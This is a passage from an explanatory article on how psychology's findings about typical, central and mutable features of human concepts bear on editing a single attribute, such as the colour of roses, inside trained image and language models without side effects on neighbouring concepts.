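# Removing a typical feature from a learned concept: what human categories predict and what model editing shows

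## What are typical features, neighboring concepts and model edits?

A typical feature of a concept is one that most of its members have, or that people often list for it, although no definition requires it. Red is typical of roses and flight is typical of birds, but a white rose is still a rose and a penguin is still a bird. Computer models trained on text and pictures learn the same associations, because people's captions and photographs are full of red roses. Since about 2020, researchers have been developing ways to change such an association directly inside a trained model. Psychologists have half a century of findings on how features are related in people's concepts, and these findings bear on whether researchers can change one feature of one concept in a model without changing anything else.

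Suppose an image generator draws red roses whenever a prompt doesn't specify their color, and its owner wants blue ones. After the edit, "a vase of roses" should produce blue roses, while tulips and poppies should stay as they were. Tulips and poppies are neighboring concepts, meaning that they are similar to the edited concept but distinct from it. Poppies also share the feature the owner wants to change, the color red. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) made this edit with a method they call TIME in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their roses in a vase turned blue and their poppy field stayed red. This is encouraging, but one poppy field is limited evidence, and some prompts have no obvious right answer, such as whether the flowers on a Valentine's card should turn blue.

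### Concepts without definitions

The classical theory, the oldest account of concepts, holds that a concept consists of simpler concepts that state necessary and sufficient conditions for falling under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the standard example: something is a bachelor if, and only if, it is an unmarried man. If "rose" had a definition like that, an editor would know which features could safely be changed. Either the definition would include color, making a blue rose a contradiction, or color would be free to vary.

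The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that philosophers have produced few such definitions that work. The Encyclopedia of the Mind adds that vague concepts such as "bald" and "short" are a problem for definitions because they have no sharp boundaries. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that a word can instead cover its cases through family resemblance. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, illustrated the idea with letters. In the set AB, BC, CD, DE, every item shares a letter with another item, but no letter appears in all of them.

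According to prototype theory, people notice that feathers, wings and flight tend to occur together among creatures, and they form a concept around that cluster. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) describes a concept as having a prototype, which is a list of weighted attributes describing an idealized member, a way of scoring how similar a thing is to the prototype, and a threshold above which people count the thing as a member. A robin has nearly all the attributes on the bird list. A penguin scores lower because it can't fly, but it still clears the threshold. The prototype is an abstraction, and no actual bird has to match it.

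Hampton doesn't apply the theory to every concept. A grandmother is the mother of a parent whether or not she bakes cookies, and prime numbers can be defined without a prototype. The psychologist Lance Rips raised a harder objection. He told people about a bird-like creature that hazardous chemicals had turned into something like an insect. They judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird, which shouldn't happen if similarity alone decides membership. But in Hampton's own earlier work, when the offspring of two zebras looked and behaved like a horse after a special diet, only a third of participants said it was really a zebra. So surface features seem to count toward membership, but they probably don't decide it alone.

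### Where typicality comes from

Rosch and Mervis tested whether shared features could explain why people find some members of a category more typical than others. They used six broad categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), each with 20 members that earlier participants had rated for typicality. The furniture ranged from chair, the most typical, to telephone, the least. Each of 400 students got six words and had a minute and a half per word to list attributes, so 20 people described each item. Two judges removed clearly false attributes and filled in obvious omissions. Each attribute's weight was the number of category members that had it, and an item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' weights.

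Rankings by family resemblance closely matched rankings by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Four categories had a single attribute that all 20 members shared, and two had none. In three of those four, the shared attribute also applied to many things outside the category, such as "you eat it" for fruit. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had 2; for fruit the counts were 16 and 0. Rosch and Mervis think people feel sure that a definition must exist, even when they can't produce it, because they call to mind the most typical examples, which do have a lot in common.

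Pictures of particular objects gave similar results. With 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, the correlations ranged from 0.69 (lamps) to 0.94 (cars).

Rosch and Mervis's findings about neighboring categories matter more for the blue rose. They asked participants to imagine that "chair" had been a wrong but very close guess, and to guess again. The most common second guesses were sofa, stool and cushion; for "car" they were truck, bus and motorcycle. The more typical the chair or car in a picture, the fewer attributes it shared with those contrasting categories (correlations of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars). A typical car therefore tends to have less in common with a bus than an unusual car does.

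Natural categories differ in many ways at once, so these results don't show that overlap causes anything. The two psychologists therefore also made up categories out of short strings of letters and digits. In one experiment, all the strings in a category were equally related to one another and differed only in how many characters they shared with another category. Students made an average of 7.1 errors in learning the strings with the least overlap and 12.6 in learning those with the most, and they rated the overlapping strings as much poorer examples. The experiment had only 20 students, but it is the cleanest evidence in the paper that the contents of a neighboring category affect how people see this one.

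### Category validity and cue validity

Two probabilities make the link between a feature and a category exact. Category validity is the probability that something has the feature, given that it belongs to the category. Cue validity runs in the opposite direction: it is the probability that something belongs to the category, given that it has the feature. Imagine a garden with 300 flowers, 180 of them red (the numbers are invented):

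| Flower | Number | Red ones | Category validity of red | Cue validity of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roses | 100 | 60 | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/180 = 0.33 |
| Tulips | 100 | 30 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 30/180 = 0.17 |
| Poppies | 100 | 90 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 90/180 = 0.50 |

Most of the roses are red, but a red flower is more likely to be something else. By contrast, if 95 of the 100 roses have thorns and no tulip or poppy does, thorns have a category validity of 0.95 for roses and a cue validity of 1. Cue validity also depends on which other things are counted. If the count included a few hundred strawberries in the garden, red would be a far weaker sign of a rose.

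If every rose became blue, 120 red flowers would remain, 90 of them poppies. The cue validity of red for poppies would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the poppies hadn't changed. Changing a feature in one concept therefore changes its cue validity for neighbors that share it. The table also shows that a "default" color is a distribution. Hampton points out that a single apple has one color, while the class of apples has a range of colors. Someone who wants blue roses by default has to decide whether every rose of unstated color should be blue, or just most of them.

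### Exemplar theory

Exemplar theory, the main rival of prototype theory, says that people store memories of individual roses rather than an idealized description. They classify a new flower by comparing it with those memories and with their memories of tulips and poppies. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer reported in 1978 that a model of this kind predicted people's classifications better than a class of models that included prototypes. Later experiments with dot patterns favored prototypes, and people may well use both. Exemplar theory handles atypical members well, since a penguin can match a remembered penguin without resembling the average bird. A prototype would include "roses are red" as an entry in a description, which an editor could at least imagine rewriting, but a store of exemplars has no single entry to rewrite, because "roses are red" is true of it only in the sense that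 most of the remembered roses are red. Rosch and Mervis's family-resemblance correlations don't decide between the two theories, and they offered them as a description of how categories are structured, without committing to any mental process.

### Feature norms

Researchers find out which features are typical of a concept by asking people. A set of feature norms is a collection of the properties that people write down when they see a word. Ken McRae and colleagues published the most widely used set in 2005. It has 541 concrete English nouns and 2,526 features, according to *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023). The entry for "duck", as quoted in *Domain Embeddings for Generating Complex Descriptions of Concepts in Italian Language* (2024), mixes appearance, behavior and general knowledge: a duck waddles, quacks, has webbed feet and lives in ponds,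 and people hunt it.

Thirty people described each concept, and McRae's team kept a feature if at least five of them had mentioned it. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, used much the same procedure in Britain with a lower cutoff of two. In their raw counts for "turtle", 23 people mentioned the shell, 8 said that turtles are green, and 4 mentioned flippers, so a cutoff of five would have excluded flippers.

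The norms have gaps that matter for predicting the side effects of an edit. Devereux and colleagues point out that "dandelion" is the only flower in the McRae set, which makes "is a flower" look like a peculiarity of dandelions. The set can't show how much a rose shares with a tulip. People also write down far less than they know. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, observe that people list a long neck for giraffes and swans and for little else, but when asked directly, most agree that a beer bottle and a cello have one too. They collected lists from people and then had two language models check which of about 8,200 features were true of which concepts. The average concept went from about 20 features to about 700, and the share of features true of only one concept fell from 78% to 5%, so a feature that people list for only one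 concept is probably shared by many. Some of the additions are surely mistakes. Still, when the richer norms and the human-only norms gave different answers about which of two things was more similar to a third, people's judgments matched the richer norms 86% of the time.

The McRae counts show how many people thought of a feature when describing a concept. They are not category validities, which are the proportions of category members that have a feature, so 8 people out of 30 saying "green" doesn't mean that 27% of turtles are green. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) converts the counts into a probability by pairing a feature with an alternative, such as cool with warm for a cucumber, and dividing the count for the first by the total for both, with a small correction for zeros. Most of the values lie near 0 or 1, because people who describe a thing as cool rarely also describe it as warm.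 Language models' preferences for the same pairs are spread much more evenly. The norms identify typical features well but give only a rough measure of how typical each one is.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

Orgad and colleagues worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image model. The following description applies to that model, and later ones may be built differently. A component called the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector for a word depends on the words around it, so the vector for "roses" in "a pack of blue roses" already contains some information about blue.

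The picture starts as random noise, which a neural network gradually removes, by default in 50 steps. This is called denoising, and the prompt steers it through cross-attention layers. In such a layer, every small region of the unfinished picture has a vector called a query, and every token of the prompt has two vectors, a key and a value. The layer compares a region's query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and gives the region the weighted average of the values. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√m)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and m is the number of entries in each key. Roughly, a region becoming petals draws mostly on the value for "roses", and if that value pushes toward red, the petals turn red.

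The model learned that roses are red by training on captioned pictures from the web. Training adjusted its weights, the stored numbers that govern all these computations, until the pictures came out right. The weights that produce keys and values from token vectors make up only 2.2% of the model. Orgad and colleagues chose to edit them because words acquire their visual meaning there.

### How a language model stores an association

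A language model predicts the next token of a text. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", it should continue with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores such associations. They fed it 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the vectors for the subject (here the Space Needle), which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal state at a time to see which ones raised the probability again. The feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, small two-stage networks that every token passes through, stood out. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring the contribution of one such block recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same position.

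Meng and colleagues concluded that a feed-forward block works like a lookup table. Its first stage turns the subject into a key, and its second stage, a matrix W, turns the key into a value that carries facts about the subject. These keys and values are different from the ones in attention. W as a whole maps the key for the Space Needle to a value that carries "Seattle", so no single number in W stores that fact. The same matrix also maps many other keys to their values.

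A weight edit changes some of these stored numbers and keeps the rest. The change lasts and affects every later user of the model, whereas typing "blue" into a prompt affects one picture. To move the Space Needle to Paris, Meng and colleagues compute a key k for the Space Needle and a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". They then replace W with the matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk = v and otherwise disturbs the existing keys and values as little as possible. Some disturbance can remain, so an edit needs testing on more than its target. An attribute-level edit is a weight edit that targets one feature of one concept, such as the color of roses.

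### When an edit has worked

Researchers judge edits by three measures. Efficacy is success on the prompt used for the edit, generality is success on other prompts that the edit should cover, and specificity is the degree to which everything else stays unchanged. Orgad and colleagues built a test set of 147 edits around these measures. One entry changes "a dog" into "a green dog". A puppy, a bulldog, a chihuahua, an angry dog and a pixel-art dog should then also be green, but a cat, a bunny, a hyena, a fox and a wolf should not. For each prompt they generate 24 images and use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, to test whether each image is closer to "a puppy" or "a green puppy". The share of green puppies counts toward generality, and the share of cats that still look ordinary counts toward specificity.

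An edit's measured specificity depends heavily on which other facts are tested. Meng and colleagues first checked their edits against facts drawn at random, and even crude methods looked harmless. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training, here on the new fact), GPT-2 XL got 23.2% of unrelated facts right, against 24.2% before. They then built a second test from neighboring subjects for which the old answer is still true. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, other Seattle landmarks should stay in Seattle. Fine-tuned models scored 40.4% on this test, against 78.1% for the unedited model, so a test that leaves out neighboring subjects will miss most of the damage.

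The green puppy is wanted carry-over, because the edit reached a case it should cover. A green cat would be spillover, a change to something the edit should have left alone. The tester decides where to draw the line between the two. Orgad and colleagues count the chihuahua as a case the edit should cover and the wolf as one it should leave alone. This follows the dictionary, although a wolf arguably looks more like a typical dog than a chihuahua does. Spillover can also occur inside the edited concept. If the roses turn blue and lose their thorns, the edit has changed a property it wasn't meant to change, unless people would expect the thorns to change with the color. That depends on the color's mutability, meaning how easily people can imagine a rose that isn't red but is otherwise the same.

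## Which features can people take away from a concept without rethinking the rest?

Nearly all oranges and wheels are round. People can picture a square orange that still has its peel, juice and taste, but a square wheel doesn't roll, so they would have to rethink the whole object to make sense of it. Roundness is therefore typical of both things but mutable only in oranges. *Feature Centrality and Conceptual Coherence* (Sloman, Love and Ahn, 1997) uses this contrast in its study of mutability and its opposite, centrality. Many other features depend on a central feature, so people can't remove it without changing the others.

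A feature's mutability depends on the concept, so color isn't mutable or immutable in general. For example, people might easily imagine a rose that isn't red even if they struggle to imagine blood that isn't. Several of the experiments below included questions about color, though none were about roses.

### Straight bananas and straight boomerangs

If typicality and centrality are different, there should be features that are equally typical of two things but more central to one of them. Medin and Shoben (1988) went looking for such features in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*. People think that bananas and boomerangs are always curved, but the reason for the curve is much more obvious in a boomerang. (Experts told the two psychologists that only one of three types of boomerang is curved. This doesn't affect the experiment, which depends on what the participants believed.)

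The psychologists asked 24 students how many bananas in 100 are straight, how many boomerangs are straight, and so on for other pairs. They kept a pair only if at least 20 students answered 0 or 1 for both members. This was a strict test, and even black bridal gowns failed it. Another 14 students then rated, from 0 to 10, how well a straight banana would still belong to the category of bananas. Fifteen pairs passed, including these:

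| Changed feature | Expected to matter less | Rating | Expected to matter more | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Banana | 3.79 | Boomerang | 1.14 |
| Square | Cantaloupe | 2.36 | Basketball | 0.21 |
| Polka-dot | Fire hydrant | 7.43 | Yield sign | 3.71 |
| Yellow | Cherry | 4.29 | Blood | 1.86 |
| Pink | Money | 3.71 | Grass | 2.57 |
| Green | Swan | 3.21 | Clouds | 2.29 |
| Flying | Ostrich | 2.00 | Whale | 1.21 |
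| Two-wheeled | Car | 2.43 | Truck | 2.43 |

In 14 of the 15 pairs, more students favored the item the psychologists had expected. Frequency can't explain this, because students thought that practically none of these things exist. Cue validity might, since a curved shape may be a better clue to boomerangs than to bananas. Medin and Shoben didn't measure cue validity, but they doubt that it explains the whole pattern, because the way an animal moves should be at least as good a clue to a whale as to an ostrich.

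Their explanation is that people work out what else would have to change. A flying whale would need wings, a much slimmer body and some means of propulsion, while an ostrich might need only shorter legs and a shorter neck. Students who gave green swans high ratings often mentioned selective breeding, so they had thought of a way for the bird to change color and still be a swan.

The two psychologists chose the pairs by intuition, so the experiment shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are. It also shows that color isn't always superficial, since yellow blood hardly counts as blood, even though a polka-dot fire hydrant is still a fairly good fire hydrant.

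Another of their experiments suggests why. They asked 46 students which two of three colored things were most alike. Each student judged a given set of colors for only one kind of thing. For hair, 73% chose white and gray. For clouds, 57% chose gray and black. Medin and Shoben think that people group white hair with gray because both come with age, and gray clouds with black because both come with storms. If that's right, a person who imagines a white cloud turning gray also imagines that rain is more likely.

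### Ten questions about 41 features

Medin and Shoben compared the same feature in two concepts. Sloman and colleagues asked whether the features within one concept form an order, from easiest to hardest to remove, and whether that order differs from other ways of ranking them. They used nine features each of chairs, acoustic guitars and apples, and 14 of robins.

The features came from an earlier study by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues. As Love and Sloman (1995) explain in *Mutability and the Determinants of Conceptual Transformability*, Rosch's team had students list features and dropped those that fewer than a third mentioned. Seven judges then deleted any feature they thought wasn't true of all members of the category, and added others they thought were. The 41 features are therefore nearly all highly typical, which makes it harder to see how typicality and mutability differ. Only one of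 the features, the robin's red breast, is a color.

Sloman and colleagues put ten questions about each feature to students, mostly in separate groups of 20. For apples and growing on trees, the questions were roughly these:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Surprise | How surprising would an apple that didn't grow on a tree be? |
| Ease of imagining | How easily can you picture a real one? |
| Goodness of example | How good an example of an apple would it be? |
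| Similarity to an ideal | How similar would it be to an apple with all the usual features? |
| Naming | Would people still call it an apple? |
| Variability | What percentage of apples grow on trees? |
| Cue validity | What percentage of things that grow on trees are apples? |
| Inferential potency | If you knew only that something grows on trees, what share of an apple's features would you expect it to have? |
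| Prominence | How much does growing on trees stand out when you think of an apple? |
| Availability | Do apples grow on trees? (yes or no, answered quickly) |

The four measures of mutability are surprise, ease of imagining, goodness of example and similarity to an ideal. To measure variability, the psychologists asked for a feature's category validity, the proportion p of category members that have it, and converted this with the formula p(1 − p). If 90% of apples have a feature, its variability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If half of them have it, the variability is 0.25, the highest possible value.

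The four measures of mutability correlated closely with one another (0.79 to 0.88 in absolute value). Different students answered each question, so this is good evidence that the measures capture something real. Naming correlated with them just as strongly (0.79 to 0.91), and variability nearly as strongly (0.66 to 0.75). So if people think almost every member of a category has a feature, they usually also find it hard to imagine a member without it. But the correlation between variability and ease of imagining differed a lot between categories. It was 0.93 for chairs, 0.74 for apples, 0.53 for robins and 0.23 for guitars.

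Cue validity was almost unrelated to mutability, with correlations no larger than 0.15 in magnitude. Students estimated that 34% of things with a red breast are robins, the highest cue validity in the study. Yet when Sloman and colleagues ranked the robin's 14 features from most central to most mutable, the red breast came eighth. Eating came third, although it hardly helps to identify a robin because all animals eat. People can therefore recognize something by its color without finding it hard to imagine that thing in a different color.

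Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales behind many correlations, gave much the same result. One scale accounted for 53% of the variation. The mutability measures, naming and variability all followed it closely, with loadings (roughly, correlations with the scale) between 0.86 and 0.96, ignoring sign. Cue validity and inferential potency formed another scale, accounting for 17%. The psychologists labeled a third scale, accounting for 12%, "salience", but prominence and availability ran in opposite directions on it, so they probably do not measure the same thing. Students had also confirmed most of the true statements, which left little variation in availability to analyze.

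Mutability is clearly different from cue validity. But category validity and mutability fall on the same scale, so this study alone can't show that being present in most members and being hard to remove are different properties of a feature.

### Calculating centrality from dependencies

Why are some features harder to remove? Sloman and colleagues propose that dependencies make the difference: the more strongly a concept's other features rely on a feature, the more central it is, and reliance by central features counts for more. To test this, they showed 20 more students all the features of a category, each in its own circle, and asked them to draw an arrow from each feature to every feature that it depended on. Three colors of marker stood for weak, medium and strong dependencies, which counted as 1, 2 and 3. The psychologists averaged the drawings and calculated centrality with this equation:

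c(i, t+1) = Σⱼ d(i, j) × c(j, t)

Here c(i, t) is the centrality of feature i after t rounds of calculation, and d(i, j) is how strongly feature j depends on feature i. Every feature starts with a centrality of 0.5. In each round, feature i's new centrality is the sum of d(i, j) × c(j, t) over all other features j.

Take three features of birds, with invented dependencies. Each row shows how strongly the other features depend on the one at the left:

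| | Wings | Flying | Nesting in trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Flying | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Nesting in trees | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Flying depends strongly on wings (3), and nesting in trees depends on them a little (1). Each feature starts with a score of 0.5. After one round, wings score 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2, flying scores 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, and nesting scores 0.5. After two rounds, the scores are 5, 3 and 1.5. The scores keep growing, but their ratios settle after a few dozen rounds at about 3.43 : 2.33 : 1. Each further round multiplies all three scores by about 2.33. The scores are then proportional to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

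Wings rank as the most central feature and nesting as the most mutable. Adding up each row would give the same order, with scores of 4 for wings, 3 for flying and 1 for nesting. The repeated rounds increase the lead of wings over flying because much of the score for wings comes from flying, which is fairly central, while some of the score for flying comes from nesting, on which little depends.

The equation can rank features only if their dependencies include loops, such as the one created by the weak dependence of wings on flying in the table. Suppose instead that flying depended on wings, nesting depended on flying, and there were no other dependencies. Nesting would drop to zero in the first round because nothing depends on it. Flying would drop to zero in the second round and wings in the third, leaving no ranking. The students' averaged drawings probably had many loops, since people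 sometimes disagree about which way an arrow should point.

Sloman and colleagues then compared the model's ranking of the features with the students' ratings. These are the sizes of the rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Measure | Chair | Guitar | Apple | Robin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
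| Goodness of example | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Similarity to an ideal | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Variability | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

All the correlations were in the predicted direction, which is impressive for such a simple equation, especially since the psychologists hadn't adjusted anything in the model to fit the ratings. But the chair raises the averages a lot, and some of the other fits are poor. In an earlier publication of part of this work, Love and Sloman reported that the guitar and apple results for ease of imagining were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With only nine features in each of those categories, a few ratings can change a correlation substantially.

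It's also unclear whether the repeated rounds of calculation are necessary. When Sloman and colleagues just added up the dependencies on each feature, the fit to ease of imagining was worse for chairs, guitars and apples but better for robins (0.75 instead of 0.59), and none of the differences was statistically significant. When they ignored the direction of the dependencies, the fit fell to 0.23 for guitars and 0.15 for robins. So direction probably matters, whether or not people do anything like the full calculation.

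The bottom row of the table makes it hard to separate typicality from centrality, because the model predicted variability about as well as mutability. One plausible reason is that things seldom lack a feature that much else depends on. For example, a robin without wings wouldn't live long, and nobody would buy a chair without a seat.

### Experiments that changed the dependencies

*Mutability, Conceptual Transformation, and Context* (Love, 1996) tested whether dependencies make features harder to remove, which correlations between arrows and ratings don't show. The 20 participants read a statement such as "The robin can fly" for three seconds and then rated from 1 to 9 how hard it was to imagine the robin without wings. Flying depends on wings, and the average rating after reminders of this kind was 7.37, compared with 5.52 after a statement about an unrelated feature. But reminding people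 that robins have wings hardly changed how hard it was to imagine one that couldn't fly (5.16 compared with 5.06).

Love's result supports the idea that dependencies work in one direction. It also means that a feature's mutability varies with context. Love suggests that a robin's red breast would be harder to imagine away in a conversation about mating, where its color matters, than in one about flight.

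Sloman and colleagues invented concepts so that they could control which features depended on which. They told 25 students about imaginary diseases with three symptoms each. In one disease, symptom S caused symptom V, which caused symptom L. In others, one symptom merely followed another in time or depended on it in an unspecified way. In still others, the symptoms were unrelated. The students rated how easy it was to imagine a patient who had a given disease but lacked one of its symptoms, with 9 meaning "very easy".

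| Relation between symptoms | Central symptom missing | Peripheral symptom missing |
|---|---|---|
| One causes the next | 3.28 | 5.92 |
| One depends on another | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| One follows another in time | 3.52 | 5.56 |
| No relation | 4.52 | 5.28 |
| Average | 3.55 | 5.59 |

A patient without the central symptom, the one at the start of the chain, was harder to imagine. The averages of 3.55 and 5.59 understate the difference because they include the diseases with no relations, in which no symptom was really central. The averages without those diseases are 3.23 and 5.69. Another 21 students did the experiment without the diagrams that had accompanied the descriptions, with similar results (4.40 against 6.20 overall).

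This is the most direct evidence for the theory, because the students knew only what the experimenters told them about the symptoms. It is less convincing evidence for the further claim that the kind of relation doesn't matter. In the repeat experiment, the gap between central and peripheral symptoms was 1.38 points for "depends on", 2.76 for causes and 2.90 for order in time. These gaps didn't differ reliably, but with 21 students the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

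The experiment doesn't support the exact equation, either. The chain from S to V to L runs only one way, so the equation would reduce the importance of all three symptoms to zero, yet the students treated S as more important than L. A version of the model that gave every feature some starting weight in each round would avoid this problem, but Sloman and colleagues didn't test one.

### Naming a thing and imagining it

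A blue beret that turns yellow is no longer a blue beret, but it's easy to imagine because nothing else about the beret has to change. Sloman and colleagues use this example to separate the question of whether a thing keeps its name without a feature from the question of whether people can imagine it without that feature. People had answered these two questions almost identically for apples, chairs, guitars and robins.

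Polar bears are a more natural example. Whiteness matters a lot to whether people call an animal a polar bear, but fairly little to their idea of what a polar bear is. More of the animal's other features depend on its claws than on its white fur. But all bears have claws, so people rely on color to distinguish polar bears from other bears when naming them.

Ahn and Sloman (1997) tested the distinction in *Distinguishing Name Centrality From Conceptual Centrality*, an experiment that also appears in the longer paper with Love. They paired nine specific categories with nine broader ones and chose a feature for each. Cardinals are red, for example, and birds have wings. Birch trees have white bark, and trees have trunks. Seventeen students imagined each thing without its feature and rated how hard the change was. They also rated how appropriate the name would still be. In the results below,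 9 means that the feature matters most:

| | Importance for imagining | Importance for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Specific categories (a cardinal's red) | 2.81 | 5.42 |
| Broader categories (a bird's wings) | 4.28 | 5.90 |

In eight of the nine pairs, people found the features of the specific category easier to imagine away than those of the broader one. But the specific category's features mattered almost as much to the name. Ahn and Sloman suggest that names depend on category validity, the proportion of members that have the feature, while ease of imagining depends on what else relies on the feature. If so, a feature can be true of every member of a category and still be easy to imagine away.

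The psychologists chose the features to bring out this difference, so the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs. Four of the nine specific features were colors: a cardinal's red, a birch's white bark, the blue of Levi's jeans and the green of green seedless grapes. The level of description probably matters for roses too, since a rose that changes color no longer belongs to the specific category "red rose" but is still a rose.

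### Overestimating how common a central feature is

A final experiment by Sloman and colleagues tested the two properties against each other. Twenty-nine students read a description of the Semang, a people of the Malay Peninsula, that mentioned a tattoo, a scar and a cheek piercing. In one version, a young man had to get the tattoo before he could get the scar, and the piercing was unrelated to both. Other students read versions with the marks' roles switched. All the students then looked through profiles of 24 young men, rated for each mark how similar a man without it would be to an ideal man with all three, and estimated how common each mark was.

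| Role of the mark | Actual frequency | Estimated frequency | Similarity to an ideal without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the others | 67% | 43.9% | 6.0 |
| Depends on another mark | 50% | 52.3% | 5.3 |
| Another mark depends on it | 62.5% | 57.3% | 4.5 |

A lower similarity rating means that losing the mark made more difference. The unrelated mark was the most common of the three, but students thought it was the rarest, and losing it made the least difference to them. This result separates centrality from actual frequency, which the ratings of chairs and robins couldn't do. There was no statistically significant difference between a mark that depended on another and the mark it depended on, so this experiment adds little evidence about whether the direction of dependence matters.

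It also gives a reason to be careful with people's estimates of category validity. If people overestimate how common a feature is when other features depend on it, this bias may explain some of the close agreement between variability and mutability. A student who finds a wingless robin hard to imagine might for that reason give a higher estimate of the percentage of robins with wings.

### Problems with asking people to imagine

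Participants didn't always imagine what the experimenters asked them to. Being alive should be one of a robin's most central features, since eating, flying and laying eggs all depend on it, yet it ranked 13th of 14 features. Sloman and colleagues think that many students couldn't imagine a real robin that wasn't living and pictured a toy or a decomposing bird instead, which made the change seem easy. The psychologists had told participants to think only of real robins, and they discarded about 9% of the ease-of-imagining answers because participants said afterward that they had drastically changed what they were thinking about. But some people didn't notice the change. When the psychologists left out one feature with this problem from each of the guitar, apple and robin categories, the model's fit to ease of imagining rose to between 0.66 and 0.74 in those categories.

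Response times avoid some of the difficulties with rating scales. In another of Love's experiments, 20 students pressed a key once they had imagined an object, such as a cucumber, that lacked a certain feature but was otherwise normal. They took 5.2 seconds on average for central features and 4.4 seconds for mutable ones. When they only had to confirm that the object had the feature, the times were almost the same (1.37 and 1.36 seconds), so the central features weren't just harder to read or remember. Still, students who pressed the key may only have thought they had imagined the object, because they may have forgotten to adjust other features that should have changed with the missing one.

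Removing a feature is also different from replacing it. Most of the questions were about a robin without a red breast, and few were about a robin with a blue one. A replacement may depend on other features that the concept lacks. Sloman and colleagues point out that people are more likely to take "frog car" to mean a green car than a car that hops, because hopping depends on features that cars don't have. Someone who gives a rose a new color therefore has to consider both what depended on the old color and what the new one would require.

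Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students at American universities, and the detailed ratings cover only four familiar categories. A rose grower might see many more connections between a flower's color and the rest of the plant than a student does. Participants also imagined one unusual robin for only a few seconds and presumably kept their usual beliefs about robins afterward, whereas an edit to a model's weights lasts.

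Some evidence suggests that centrality matters less when people aren't asked directly about a missing feature. *The modifier effect and property mutability* (Hampton, Passanisi and Jonsson, 2011) examined how people judge a general statement less likely to be true when it concerns a narrower group. They might be less sure that mountain roses have thorns, for example, than that roses do. The researchers expected this drop to be bigger for mutable features than for central ones, since people should be readier to believe that an unusual rose lacks a mutable feature. Five experiments found no such difference. A sixth did, after adding a short context that made the unusual things more believable, so people may need some reason to take an unusual rose seriously before they work out which of its features would change.

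## How do features that occur together bind concepts to one another?

Centrality concerns which features rely on which. A simpler fact about features is which ones turn up together, whatever the reason. Feathers and beaks are correlated features, because things with feathers have beaks more often than chance would have it. A table of eight animals is enough to calculate how strong the correlation is, with 1 meaning that the animal has the feature:

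| Animal | Feathers | Beak | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eagle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penguin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Turtle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the eight animals have feathers and four have beaks. If the two features were unrelated, the share of animals with both would be about 3/8 × 4/8, or 19%. The real share is 3/8, or 37.5%. The correlation r rescales this difference so that 0 means the features are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together:

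r = (P(both) − P(A) × P(B)) / √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

The correlation (r) is 0.77 between feathers and beaks but only 0.47 between feathers and flying. The second is lower because the penguin has feathers but can't fly, and the bat flies without feathers. Psychologists often report r², the share of variation two features have in common, which is 60% for the first pair and 22% for the second.

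The correlations depend heavily on which animals the table includes. If it listed only the robin, the eagle and the penguin, every animal would have feathers, so feathers couldn't correlate with any other feature.

### Correlations in living things and artifacts

Many psychologists believed that concepts form around clusters of correlated features, but for a long time they had little evidence of this from everyday concepts. In 1984, Barbara Malt and Edward Smith calculated feature correlations within broad categories and tested whether adding them to Rosch and Mervis's family-resemblance scores better predicted people's judgments of how typical things are. The correlations improved the predictions only slightly, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant, according to *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning* (McRae, Seidenberg and de Sa, 1997).

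McRae and colleagues thought typicality ratings were a poor test of whether people use correlations between features, because someone rating the typicality of a robin has time to think and can draw on all sorts of knowledge. They expected correlations to matter in the fraction of a second it takes to understand a word, when some features bring to mind others that usually occur with them.

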